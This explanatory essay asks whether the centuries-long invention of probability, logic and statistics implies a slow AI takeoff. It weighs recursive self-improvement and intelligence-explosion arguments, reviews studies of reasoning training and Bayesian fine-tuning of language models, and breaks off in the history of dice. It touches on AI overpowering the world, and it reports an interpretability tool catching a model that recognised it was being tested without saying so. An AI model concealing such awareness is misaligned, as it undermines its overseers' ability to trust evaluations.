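# What the Slow Invention of Probability, Logic and Statistics Implies for AI Takeoff Speed

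## The argument and the terms it uses

People have thrown dice for thousands of years, but the mathematics of chance dates only from the 1650s, when the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about a gambling problem. A good school pupil today can follow the arithmetic in those letters. Formal logic and statistics also took centuries and the work of many people to develop. All three are now among the strongest aids to reasoning that anyone has made.

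Humans took most of 2,500 years to improve their own reasoning by inventing logic, probability and statistics. The argument from slow invention is that a machine trying to improve its own reasoning would be slow too. Some sceptics use this argument to dispute forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers already use AI systems to help design and program the next ones, and many people expect that loop to take AI quickly from human ability to something far beyond it.

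### What counts as a slow takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of when AI will reach human ability are usually called timelines. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a teaching text from a French AI safety centre, separates the two at the point when AI reaches human ability, with timelines covering the period before and takeoff speed the period after. Someone might expect human-level AI next year and then decades of gradual improvement, or human-level AI only in 2080 and then AI far beyond human ability within a week.

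People use "slow" and "fast" takeoff to mean very different things. James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) summarises the view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, as a passage from human-level to dramatically superhuman ability in days or even hours. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a definition from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows by just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent.

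A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still bring the fastest growth the world economy has ever known. His essay has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because he thinks that on the gradual path weaker AI systems transform the world before powerful ones exist. The researcher Tom Davidson instead measures takeoff by the time from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He predicts that this will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes a jump from a fast but continuous climb.

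The meaning of "slow" affects how much the argument from slow invention has to prove. It is fairly easy to give reasons why takeoff will last longer than a week. Anyone who appeals to centuries of history presumably wants to show that it will last decades or more, which is much slower than what Christiano calls "slow".

### Self-improvement, explosion and formal methods

The idea behind a fast takeoff goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that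 this argument implicitly assumes each new machine can also design a better one.

Recursive self-improvement is the name for that loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems, including the ability to make further improvements. Ord uses the phrase very broadly, to include a system that rewrites its own files, a system that builds an entirely new one, the stage at which humans still do almost all of the work, and a process whose gains quickly fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up as it goes. Whether that happens depends on how the growing ability of the systems compares with the growing difficulty of further improvements, which researchers study with growth models. Someone who believes the argument from slow invention can accept that AI will improve AI, and even that it does so now, but denies that this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

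The remaining term is formal reasoning method, which here means an explicit, teachable set of rules for drawing or weighing conclusions. The probability calculus is one. Predicate logic, the modern logic of "all" and "some", is another. A small example is Laplace's rule of succession, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky works through in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works on the risks of advanced AI.) Suppose that a coin may be biased, and that before the first toss every possible degree of bias seems equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

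(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 for heads and 1/6 for tails on the next toss. Two gamblers who start from the same assumption can use it to get the same number in a few seconds. Without it, one might insist that tails is due and the other that the coin can only land heads, and they would have no way to settle the disagreement.

### The five premises

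The argument has no standard statement, but a complete version needs all of the following.

1. Formal reasoning methods greatly improved human reasoning.
2. They took centuries and many people to invent.
3. The delay came mainly from the difficulty of the ideas.
4. An AI system improving its own reasoning faces a similar task under similar limits.
5. Improved reasoning is a main driver of takeoff.

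Conclusion: AI takeoff will be slow.

Premise 1 would be false if probability, logic and statistics mostly put into symbols what able people already did well by judgement, or if they improved the thinking of only a few specialists. In that case their history would be little evidence of how long a large improvement takes.

Few people would dispute the dates behind premise 2, but it could still fail in the sense that matters, because calendar time differs from research effort (the work that people put into a problem, measured in researcher-years). If nobody works on a subject for a thousand years and a few people then work it out in a decade, it has taken over a thousand calendar years but only a few dozen researcher-years.

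Premise 3 fails if the difficulty of the ideas did not cause the delay. People may instead have lacked a convenient notation, cheap paper, a living that left time for such work, or interest in the question. An AI system trained on the contents of libraries starts with the notation and the textbooks, so it would avoid most of these obstacles, but it would still face the difficulty of coming up with hard ideas.

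Premise 4 is the one that Yudkowsky and his allies attack, and it could fail for two reasons. First, the task may differ, since human discoveries never rewrote the brain that made them (the protected level of a human reasoner), while an AI system might change its own equivalent. Second, the limits may differ, most obviously in speed. Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky's calculation that minds running a million times as fast as ours would live through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and the span from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in 20.9 hours. That span contains nearly the entire history of formal logic. Yudkowsky was asking why anyone would expect such minds to need the customary year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips.

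The 20.9 hours covers only thinking time, and researchers also have to wait for things. Yudkowsky allows for this in his reply to Chollet, where he imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. At that rate, three centuries of work would take six years. Christiano's answer to the speed argument, which Astral Codex Ten also reports, is that systems that are only moderately good at improving themselves will come before systems that excel at it, and will already have sped up progress.

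Premise 5 would fail if takeoff had little to do with better reasoning. Ord observes that recent mathematical work on recursive self-improvement has often focused on AI's efficiency, meaning how much work a given stock of computers can do, rather than its intelligence. He calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. A million copies of a competent machine researcher, growing to ten million, could transform the world without any new ideas about how to weigh evidence. Fodor doubts that extra hardware could produce a sudden jump, because developers of a promising system would already be running it on nearly the best machines they could get. His objection is weaker against software that lets the same machines do more work.

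Refuting a premise would remove one reason to expect a slow takeoff, but it would not give a reason to expect a fast one. Yudkowsky makes much the same point at the start of his reply to Chollet, where he says that an intelligence explosion might be impossible, but that a bad argument for its impossibility would still be bad.

### Who has argued this way

The argument has no single originator. Versions of it, and closely related arguments, appear in blog posts, forum comments and a few journal papers, usually with another historical example in place of probability.

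Much of this writing goes back to a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky conducted on a blog in late 2008. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Hanson expected a gradual transition like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and Yudkowsky expected one that took between a few hours and a few years. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can more or less take over the world. He then described Douglas Engelbart's team, which had come close to trying this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his group showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his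 funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's team with the human brain, which did take over the world, and attributed the difference partly to how fast each one's output became an input to further improvement.

Hanson was writing about tools, but a comment on the forum LessWrong comes much closer to the argument from slow invention. The commenter compared a self-improving AI to a Babylonian mathematician who is uploaded to a supercomputer and expected to discover modern science. The commenter thought the mathematician could not use computing power to brute-force a conceptual revolution, even with a full description of his own mind, because he would have no indication of where to look. Alexander Kruel's *Why an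 Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* gives a more general version of the worry. Kruel compares intelligence to a searchlight, and a brighter light speeds up discovery only if its reach grows faster than the distance to the next thing worth finding.

The Babylonian is a vivid but lopsided case, because he works alone with only the knowledge of his own time, while AI systems start with ours and can work in large numbers. A fairer thought experiment would be to speed up all of Babylon, including its schools and disagreements, and ask how much sooner the insights would come. The answer could be "somewhat sooner" or "a thousand times sooner", and the story is no basis for choosing between them.

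In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, the computer scientist was sceptical for another reason. He doubted that even superhuman introspection could greatly increase intelligence, because intelligence involves trying things out in the world and seeing what works. He put the chance that a human-level AI would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within five years at essentially zero. When asked about an AI with human-level speed and a fast internet connection, he said 1 per cent, since five years would at least allow some experimentation. The need for experiments is a good reason to expect delays in medicine or chip manufacture, but it applies less well to logic, which needs no laboratory. The late arrival of formal methods is interesting partly because it shows that people were slow even where the work was mostly thought.

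Other writers attribute the slowness to the fact that no single mind does the inventing. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that our problem-solving abilities reside mainly in external, collective tools, that civilisation has been improving itself recursively for a long time, and that the result has been roughly linear progress. The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, credits human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge that generations pass on and add to until no individual could have invented it alone. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology. If these writers are right, a brilliant machine on its own would not get far. But Levy also sees no obstacle in principle to AI systems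 having a cumulative culture of their own. Yudkowsky's counterexample, in the reply to Chollet, is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed the whole human tradition of Go in three days by playing against itself. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner at the end of every game, while it is rarely as clear whether a proposed new way of weighing evidence is better.

Fodor offers the fullest case for slowness from the record of science, though he does not mention probability or logic. He argues against Bostrom, whose arguments for a fast takeoff he considers circular. Bostrom suggests, for example, that AI might be held back for years by one missing insight and then, once somebody found it, leap from below human level to far above it. Fodor finds it grossly implausible that a single insight would be enough, given how complex human intelligence is and how steadily AI had progressed over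 the previous sixty years. He also argues from what he calls the speed of science. Research and engineering projects do not go from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman results in days, he says, and there is no historical example of anything like it. The objection that a superintelligence makes historical parallels irrelevant fails, because the question is how the superintelligence comes to exist, and human-level minds have to do that work until machines match people.

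That is a fair answer for progress up to human level. But takeoff begins at about that point, and from then on the researchers may themselves be machines. Fodor concedes that human-level minds running on a computer at much more than normal speed could change the timescale to some degree. He relies on other obstacles to slow progress beyond human level. Getting a mind's many subsystems to work together takes trial and error, and many algorithms are hard to split across processors. He also stresses that experiments and factories take time, but he uses this against the idea that a superintelligence could quickly overpower the rest of the world. It could still have become superintelligent quickly. Fodor sets out to refute a takeoff of days or weeks, and someone could accept all his points and still agree with Davidson's forecast of a few years.

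A commenter on Fodor's essay objected that arguments from historical parallels are extremely sensitive to the choice of parallel. Astral Codex Ten calls the habit "reference class tennis". One side cites the Industrial Revolution, which was slow, and the other answers with the atomic bomb, which went in a day from impossible to able to destroy a city. The invention of probability is one more parallel for people who expect a slow takeoff to cite. To count for more than the others, it needs premises 3 and 4, which explain why people took so long and give a reason to think the same thing would hold up a machine.

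## What a reasoning method changes in a person and in a machine

A doctor estimating a patient's chance of having a disease may use four things: facts, such as how common the disease is; a formal reasoning method for combining them; an external aid, such as good notation, a printed table or a phone app; and her brain, which does the reasoning. Any of these can improve while the others stay the same. A hospital that installs a risk calculator will get better estimates even if none of its doctors learns any probability. A doctor who memorised a formula for an exam may never think of it at a bedside.

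According to premise 1, formal reasoning methods greatly improved human reasoning. But psychologists who measured how much these methods improve individual people's reasoning have mostly found smaller gains than the usefulness of the mathematics would suggest.

### One problem worked three ways

In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals to solve a short problem. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it comes back positive for 5 per cent of people who do not have it. If someone tests positive and you know nothing else about them, what is the chance that they have the disease?

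The most common answer was 95 per cent, presumably because respondents thought that a test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time must be right the other 95. But the 5 per cent is the share of healthy people who test positive, and respondents had been asked for the share of people who test positive who are ill.

Bayes's theorem keeps the two apart. Write D for having the disease and + for testing positive:

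P(D | +) = P(+ | D) × P(D) / [P(+ | D) × P(D) + P(+ | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the base rate, the chance of disease before anyone sees a test result. If the test catches every real case, P(+ | D) is 1, and the numbers are

(1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.02.

So the chance is about 2 per cent. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer.

The same problem can be stated in counts of people. Out of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive. Of the 999 who are well, 5 per cent, or about 50, also test positive. So about 1 in 51 of the people who test positive is ill, which is again about 2 per cent. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave people a set of such problems in both forms. People reasoned correctly about 16 per cent of the time with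 percentages and about 46 per cent of the time with natural frequencies. Nobody had taught them anything in between, so the improvement came entirely from the way the information was written down, which is an external aid.

### How much training helps people

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* (1986), Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett gave adults and school pupils a short lesson on the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a more reliable guide than small ones. Some people got the rule, some got worked examples and some got both. Everyone then answered questions about ordinary situations. About 42 per cent of answers used statistical reasoning among people with no training, compared with about 64 per cent among those who got both the rule and the examples.

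A classroom exercise may only show that people can repeat what they have just heard. So the same researchers also telephoned students on an introductory statistics course, some at the start of term and some at the end, and pretended to be surveying them about sport. One question was why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. The statistical explanation is that an outstanding first season probably owes something to luck, which seldom repeats. The share of students who gave some version of that answer rose from about one in six at the start of term to more than one in three at the end. The course changed how some students reasoned outside the classroom, but most still missed the explanation after completing it.

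Training in logic helped much less. Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver (1986), in *Pragmatic Versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*, tested students before and after a university logic course with the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose E and 4. After a term of logic the students did about 3 percentage points better, which could easily have been chance. A brief lesson about obligations, such as "if you do this, then you must do that", helped more. People seem to have a workable way of thinking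 about duties and permissions already, and a teacher can build on that more easily than on truth tables.

The best evidence from a practical setting comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) compared volunteers who took a tutorial of less than an hour with volunteers who did not. The tutorial's topics included base rates, averaging several estimates and updating on new evidence. Both groups then forecast world events, and the organisers scored them by the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened. The trained forecasters did 6 to 11 per cent better in each of the four years, which is a modest improvement but a very good result for so little training.

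These experiments probably understate what formal methods have done for people, because the control groups had them too. An untrained volunteer in a forecasting tournament already thinks in percentages and has read opinion polls and weather forecasts for years. A study of how people reason without these methods would need adults who had never been to school.

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria did so in the early 1930s, in villages in Central Asia, and described the interviews in *Cognitive Development* (English edition, 1976). He told villagers that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Many who could not read declined to say. One man answered that he had only ever seen a black bear, and that each place has its own animals. Villagers with even a little schooling usually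 said "white" at once.

The first group could reason. "I have not been there, so I cannot say" follows from the principle that one should speak only about what one has seen. But they would not accept a stranger's premise for the sake of argument. The schooled villagers had not studied formal logic either, and many had also begun to work on collective farms, so it is hard to know which part of their new lives made the difference.

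Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Probability and statistics have greatly improved what people can do with tables, computers, trained colleagues and institutions that require a proper trial before approving a drug. They have improved the average person's unaided judgement much less, and formal logic, at least as universities teach it, may hardly have improved it at all.

### The objection from the protected level

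Yudkowsky would not find these small gains surprising. He wrote in 2008 that no existing training in rationality could turn a random person into Einstein, and he took this as a sign that a few quirks of brain design matter more than any amount of good advice. He also wrote that whoever first thought of Bayes's theorem "did not become a Bayesian". The inventor could apply a new rule on paper but still had the same brain, and lacked both the knowledge and the power to change it.

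His objection to arguments from history depends on this point. In his debate with Hanson, he sorted the causes of any solved problem into five levels.

| Level | What it covers | In people | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever builds the reasoner | Natural selection | Programmers at first, later the AI itself |
| Cognitive | The reasoner's own machinery | Neural circuitry | The algorithms it thinks with |
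| Metaknowledge | Discoveries about how to discover | Science, mathematics | The same |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works | The same |
| Object | The particular job | Building a bridge | The same |

Probability, logic and statistics are all metaknowledge. In people, the cognitive level is the protected one.

In Yudkowsky's argument, natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, which has stayed roughly the same for the last ten thousand. People used those brains to produce knowledge and metaknowledge, each of which helped produce more of the other, and progress was exponential or slightly faster. But, as Yudkowsky put it, "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." Now suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, which is an ordinary programming job. If the AI stores its own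 memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself. The object-level task then becomes a metacognitive one, and the AI starts its next job with a better memory. Yudkowsky thinks human history is a poor guide to how fast such a loop would run, because it contains no loop of that kind.

He did not conclude that such a loop must run fast. An optimising compiler, a program that translates code into a form that runs more quickly, can process its own code once, gain perhaps 50 per cent in speed and then never improve again. He expected most such loops either to fizzle like this or to explode. The objection to premise 4 does not depend on which happens. If the human record comes from reasoners that could not change themselves, it does not show that a reasoner that can change itself will take centuries.

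Yudkowsky considers the cognitive level so important because people overlook it. They cannot feel how their own visual cortex works, so they credit their achievements to the knowledge and methods they can see. He suggested looking at a chimpanzee to see what happens when the circuitry varies. Its brain is built on much the same plan as ours but is about a third of the size one would expect in a human, and no one has ever taught a chimpanzee to use the experimental method.

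### Brains with culture attached

Several readers replied that the loop is not new. One argued that people think with culture and machinery as well as their brains, so we should measure the whole combination, which has been improving itself for a long time. Computers, for example, already help to design better computers. On this view, looking only at the neurons misses the change because all of it is happening elsewhere.

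The training studies give this reply some support. A change of notation nearly tripled the rate of correct answers to Bayesian problems, a larger gain than a term of logic or an hour of forecasting advice produced in unaided reasoning. Yudkowsky's five levels have no obvious place for notation or software, although most of the improvement in human reasoning has arguably been in these tools.

Yudkowsky answered that inventing agriculture, and using the surplus to feed more inventors, is a different process from rewriting one's own source code, and that people should admit the difference before they argue about whether the results will be similar. Both sides have a point. Culture and tools feed back into better thinking, so self-improvement is not unprecedented. But the feedback has to pass through the human brain, whose basic limits do not change. A mathematician with the best software still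 reads at about the speed of a mathematician in 1700, can hold only a few things in mind at once, and needs some twenty years of upbringing and education. Those limits may explain much of the time it took to develop formal methods, and an AI system does not obviously share them.

Another reader objected that the brain does change. It grows new cells, and blind people who learn braille devote more of it to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he knew the brain's connections change all the time, and that by a constant brain he meant one with constant rules for adapting. This clarification is awkward when applied to modern AI.

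Hanson accepted that a mind's architecture, or basic design, can affect how fast it improves, but he expected less gain from a better one than Yudkowsky did. He cited Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s built Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that architecture is overrated and that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and he then spent decades on Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common sense. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless because its facts were only words without the machinery to use them.

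The success of language models does not clearly favour either man. They became capable by absorbing an immense amount of human knowledge, as Lenat's diagnosis suggests, but they did so through a learning process that nobody wrote out by hand, which worked far better than typing in facts ever had. If knowledge matters as much as Lenat thought, an AI that can redesign itself will gain less from doing so than Yudkowsky expected.

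### Training a network to be a Bayesian

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could read and edit its own source code. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Because training changes the weights that produce its reasoning, a network can acquire a reasoning method in a way that a person cannot from a book.

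Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried this with Bayes's theorem in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated customer and recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price. The customer has fixed preferences but does not state them. After each of the five recommendations, the customer shows which flight they wanted. There are only 624 possible customers, so a simple program can apply Bayes's theorem exactly. It starts by treating every customer as equally likely and updates the probabilities after each choice.

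This program, the Bayesian Assistant, picked the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Guessing would get 33 per cent. Human volunteers went from 39 to 47 per cent. Most of the eight language models learned little from the extra rounds, and Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, stayed at 37 per cent throughout. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much, and nor did giving them thirty rounds. (All eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far behind the current best, so the low scores are no guide to what AI can do now. The effect of the training is the interesting part.)

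The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on records of the Bayesian Assistant's conversations, ten for each simulated customer. Gemma's score after five rounds rose from 37 to 76 per cent. Other copies, trained on an assistant that always gave the right answer, reached only 61 per cent. The Bayesian Assistant makes many mistakes in the early rounds, but they are reasonable given how little evidence it has, and a model that imitates them learns how much weight to give the evidence.

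The skill also carried over to other tasks. With no further training, Gemma's score on choosing hotels rose from 37 to 66 per cent. Its score rose from 54 to 73 per cent on a shopping task with real products, where the possible preferences are too varied for anyone to write an exact Bayesian program. Models trained directly on shopping did even better. When real people played the customer, their choices often contradicted their stated preferences, and the trained models handled this better than the exact program.

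Comparing the model's jump from 37 to 76 with the 3 points that students gained from a logic course is unfair. The model practised on thousands of examples of almost exactly the task in the test, and the students did not. Qiu and colleagues also leave open how far people could learn to follow the same strategy. But no amount of teaching would remove two other differences. Each new student has to start again, whereas the trained network can be copied exactly any number of times. The researchers could also adjust every weight that affects the model's answers, while a lecturer can change how students reason only by talking to them.

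In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained Gemma model's internal activity to test whether it had become Bayesian or had only learned to sound Bayesian. They fitted simple formulas to this activity and recovered estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers. These estimates were closer to the exact Bayesian ones than those from the copy trained on right answers.

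A network may contain information without using it, so the researchers also inserted the internal activity that normally goes with, say, a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The result matched the exact calculation 77 per cent of the time for the Bayesian-trained model and 52 per cent for the other model, which is close to chance. Finally, they gave the Bayesian-trained model's estimates to the exact program, which then agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86 per cent of the time. The model by itself had agreed 84 per cent of the time, so it was making nearly the best possible use of slightly inaccurate beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model falls short of a genuine Bayesian decision maker, though it is plainly closer to one than even a person who knows Bayes's theorem is likely to be when choosing a flight.

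So training can take a method from the metaknowledge level and build a rough version of it into the reasoner, which Yudkowsky said people could not do. Yet this hardly counts as rewriting the cognitive level by his own definition of a constant brain. A network's weights correspond to a brain's connections, and the network's rule for adapting is the training algorithm, which stayed the same throughout. On that reading, the experiment was a very effective education. The researchers also chose the method, built the teacher and ran the training, and the model contributed nothing to the plan.

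### Weights are not readable code

One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an AI that understands every line of its own code and so has no need for trial and error. This description fits neural networks poorly. An AI can read and edit the code that trains a network as well as any other program, but training produces a vast list of numbers with no comments and no planned structure. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *recursive self improvement* accordingly lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder.

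The flight experiment is a small example of the difficulty. Changing the model's internal activity at a single point had no effect on its recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to alter eight layers at 33 successive positions in the text before the recommendations changed. They also tested whether the model updates its beliefs round by round or gathers all the evidence at the end. When they left open only the paths needed for round-by-round updating, the model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84 per cent to 56 per cent. When they left open only the paths needed for gathering the evidence at the end, it fell to 68 per cent. The model seems to lean towards gathering the evidence at the end, but neither account fits well. People had deliberately built a known theorem into a small network, and they still could not say exactly how the network carries it out.

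Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, has made progress but has not produced anything like source code. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully, by splitting them into parts that people can interpret. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now spends more of its time on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

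*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more successful recent tools for translating a network's internal activity into English. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured something. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool detected cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and even a good summary of what a system is thinking about falls far short of instructions for improving how it thinks.

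A model's written reasoning is not a full record either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, so less of its reasoning is available as text for people or the model to read. Some evidence in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* suggests that models can introspect on their internal states, but introspection has not taught people how their own memories work.

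Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a language model, are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. They find that relatively few neurons matter at any moment, that a short description usually covers what each one does, and that such descriptions predict when it will be active. Nick Cammarata, who works with them at the company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that networks only looked tangled because of fixable faults in early designs and weak tools for studying them, and he reports that his team can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but points out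 that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

If Cammarata is right, the obstacle may be temporary, because AI systems could study millions of neurons far faster than people can. They would still have to work out which change would make the whole system reason better. That is a separate problem from learning what each part does, as biologists found after mapping every neuron in a worm.

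### What remains of the objection

A system can improve its weights without understanding them. Natural selection produced the human brain through a process that involved no understanding, and AI developers improve their models every few months without being able to interpret the weights. They change the data or the training code, train a new model, test it and keep it if it is better. An AI system that does the same work can change its successor at every level in Yudkowsky's table, including the rule for adapting, which no human student has ever been able to change.

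Yudkowsky's objection therefore survives in a weaker form. He was right that the human record comes from reasoners with a fixed core, and we cannot simply assume in premise 4 that AI systems have the same limit. But he had in mind an AI that improves itself by inspecting its own algorithms and rewriting them in memory. Improving current neural networks instead requires training and testing, which take computers, time and many failed attempts.

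In the flight experiment, the researchers already knew the right method and had a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that could demonstrate it perfectly. The experiment is therefore a good model of how an AI might adopt probability theory, which people have worked out, but a much poorer model of how an AI might invent the next method of comparable importance. An AI inventing a new method would have no such program to copy, and someone or something would first have to work out how to tell a better way of reasoning from a worse one.

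## How probability and statistics were invented

The people who invented probability had no worked example to copy, but people had had dice for thousands of years. Madden (2026), in *Probability in the Pleistocene*, identifies small marked pieces from Wyoming, Colorado and New Mexico as two-sided dice at least 12,000 years old. He worked out which features historic sets of Native American dice share, then searched excavation reports for older objects with the same features. In Live Science's *Native Americans invented dice and games of chance*, he says they predate any evidence of dice in the Old World by 6,000 years.

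Madden suggests that the players had a basic working knowledge of chance. They may well have known that some results are rarer than others, but calculating how much rarer is much harder.

### Counting the ways dice can fall

Greek and Roman gamblers often threw knucklebones, small ankle bones from sheep that can land on any of four sides. David (1955), in *Studies in the History of Probability and Statistics I. Dicing and Gaming*, estimates that the sides worth 3 and 4 each come up about four times in ten, and the sides worth 1 and 6 each about one time in ten. The ranking of throws had little to do with their rarity. The best throw with four bones was the Venus, in which all four sides are different, which comes up about once in 26 throws. Four ones, or "dogs", was a bad throw, although on the same figures it comes up only once in 10,000.

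Most ancient cubical dice were too irregular to make it easier to see that the six faces of a fair die are equally likely. David threw three dice from the British Museum 204 times each. A fair die would show each face about 34 times. A marble die gave 54 sixes and only 23 threes, but on a finely made rock crystal die every face came up between 30 and 38 times. The owner of that die could have noticed that its faces were equally likely, but no ancient writer is known to have used the idea to calculate a chance.

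The earliest surviving probability calculations are in a Latin poem, *De Vetula*, from the middle of the thirteenth century. Three dice can show 56 different combinations if you ignore which die is which. These combinations aren't equally likely, because three ones can happen in only one way, while a one, a two and a three can happen in six, depending on which die shows which number. If you count each way separately, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely results. The poem contains both numbers. Bellhouse (2000) argues that some medieval readers clearly understood the method, and that Europe had an elementary probability calculus from about 1250.

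Three centuries later Gerolamo Cardano, an Italian doctor, mathematician and compulsive gambler, wrote a short book on games of chance. He said that the faces of a fair die should count equally, and he correctly tabulated the throws of two and three dice. David considers this the first probability worked out by theoretical argument, and Cardano the real founder of the subject, though Bellhouse's medieval poet seems to have a better claim. But Cardano also treated the four sides of a knucklebone as equally likely, an error that anyone could have found by throwing knucklebones for an evening. The book was not published until 1663, long after his death.

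Galileo took the same counting for granted when a gambler asked him why three dice total 10 more often than 9. Six combinations of numbers add up to each total, but 27 of the 216 possible throws give 10 and 25 give 9, a difference of less than one throw in a hundred.

### The two dice wagers

By 1654, mathematicians could count the results of a single throw but were much less reliable about a series of throws. That year Antoine Gombaud, a French writer and gambler who called himself the Chevalier de Méré, brought Blaise Pascal a puzzle about two bets. The first was that at least one six would appear in four throws of a die, and the second was that at least one double six would appear in 24 throws of two dice. The first bet is favourable and the second is not. This seemed puzzling because a double six is one-sixth as likely as a six, but the second bet allows six times as many throws. In a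 letter to Pierre de Fermat, translated in *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, Pascal reported that de Méré had declared arithmetic "demented".

The mistake is to add the chances of each throw, which gives the average number of sixes rather than the chance of getting at least one. Some series of throws contain two or three sixes, which raises the average, but the gambler wins the bet only once. The two bets look identical because four throws at 1/6 each and 24 throws at 1/36 each both add up to 2/3. By the same rule, six throws of one die would make a six certain, and seven would give it a probability above 1. Cardano made this mistake when he said that three throws give an even chance of a particular number, since the true chance is 0.421.

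The way round it is to calculate the chance of missing every time. A single throw fails to show a six with probability 5/6. Earlier throws do not affect later ones, so the chances of missing multiply:

- at least one six in 4 throws: 1 − (5/6)^4 = 671/1296 ≈ 0.518
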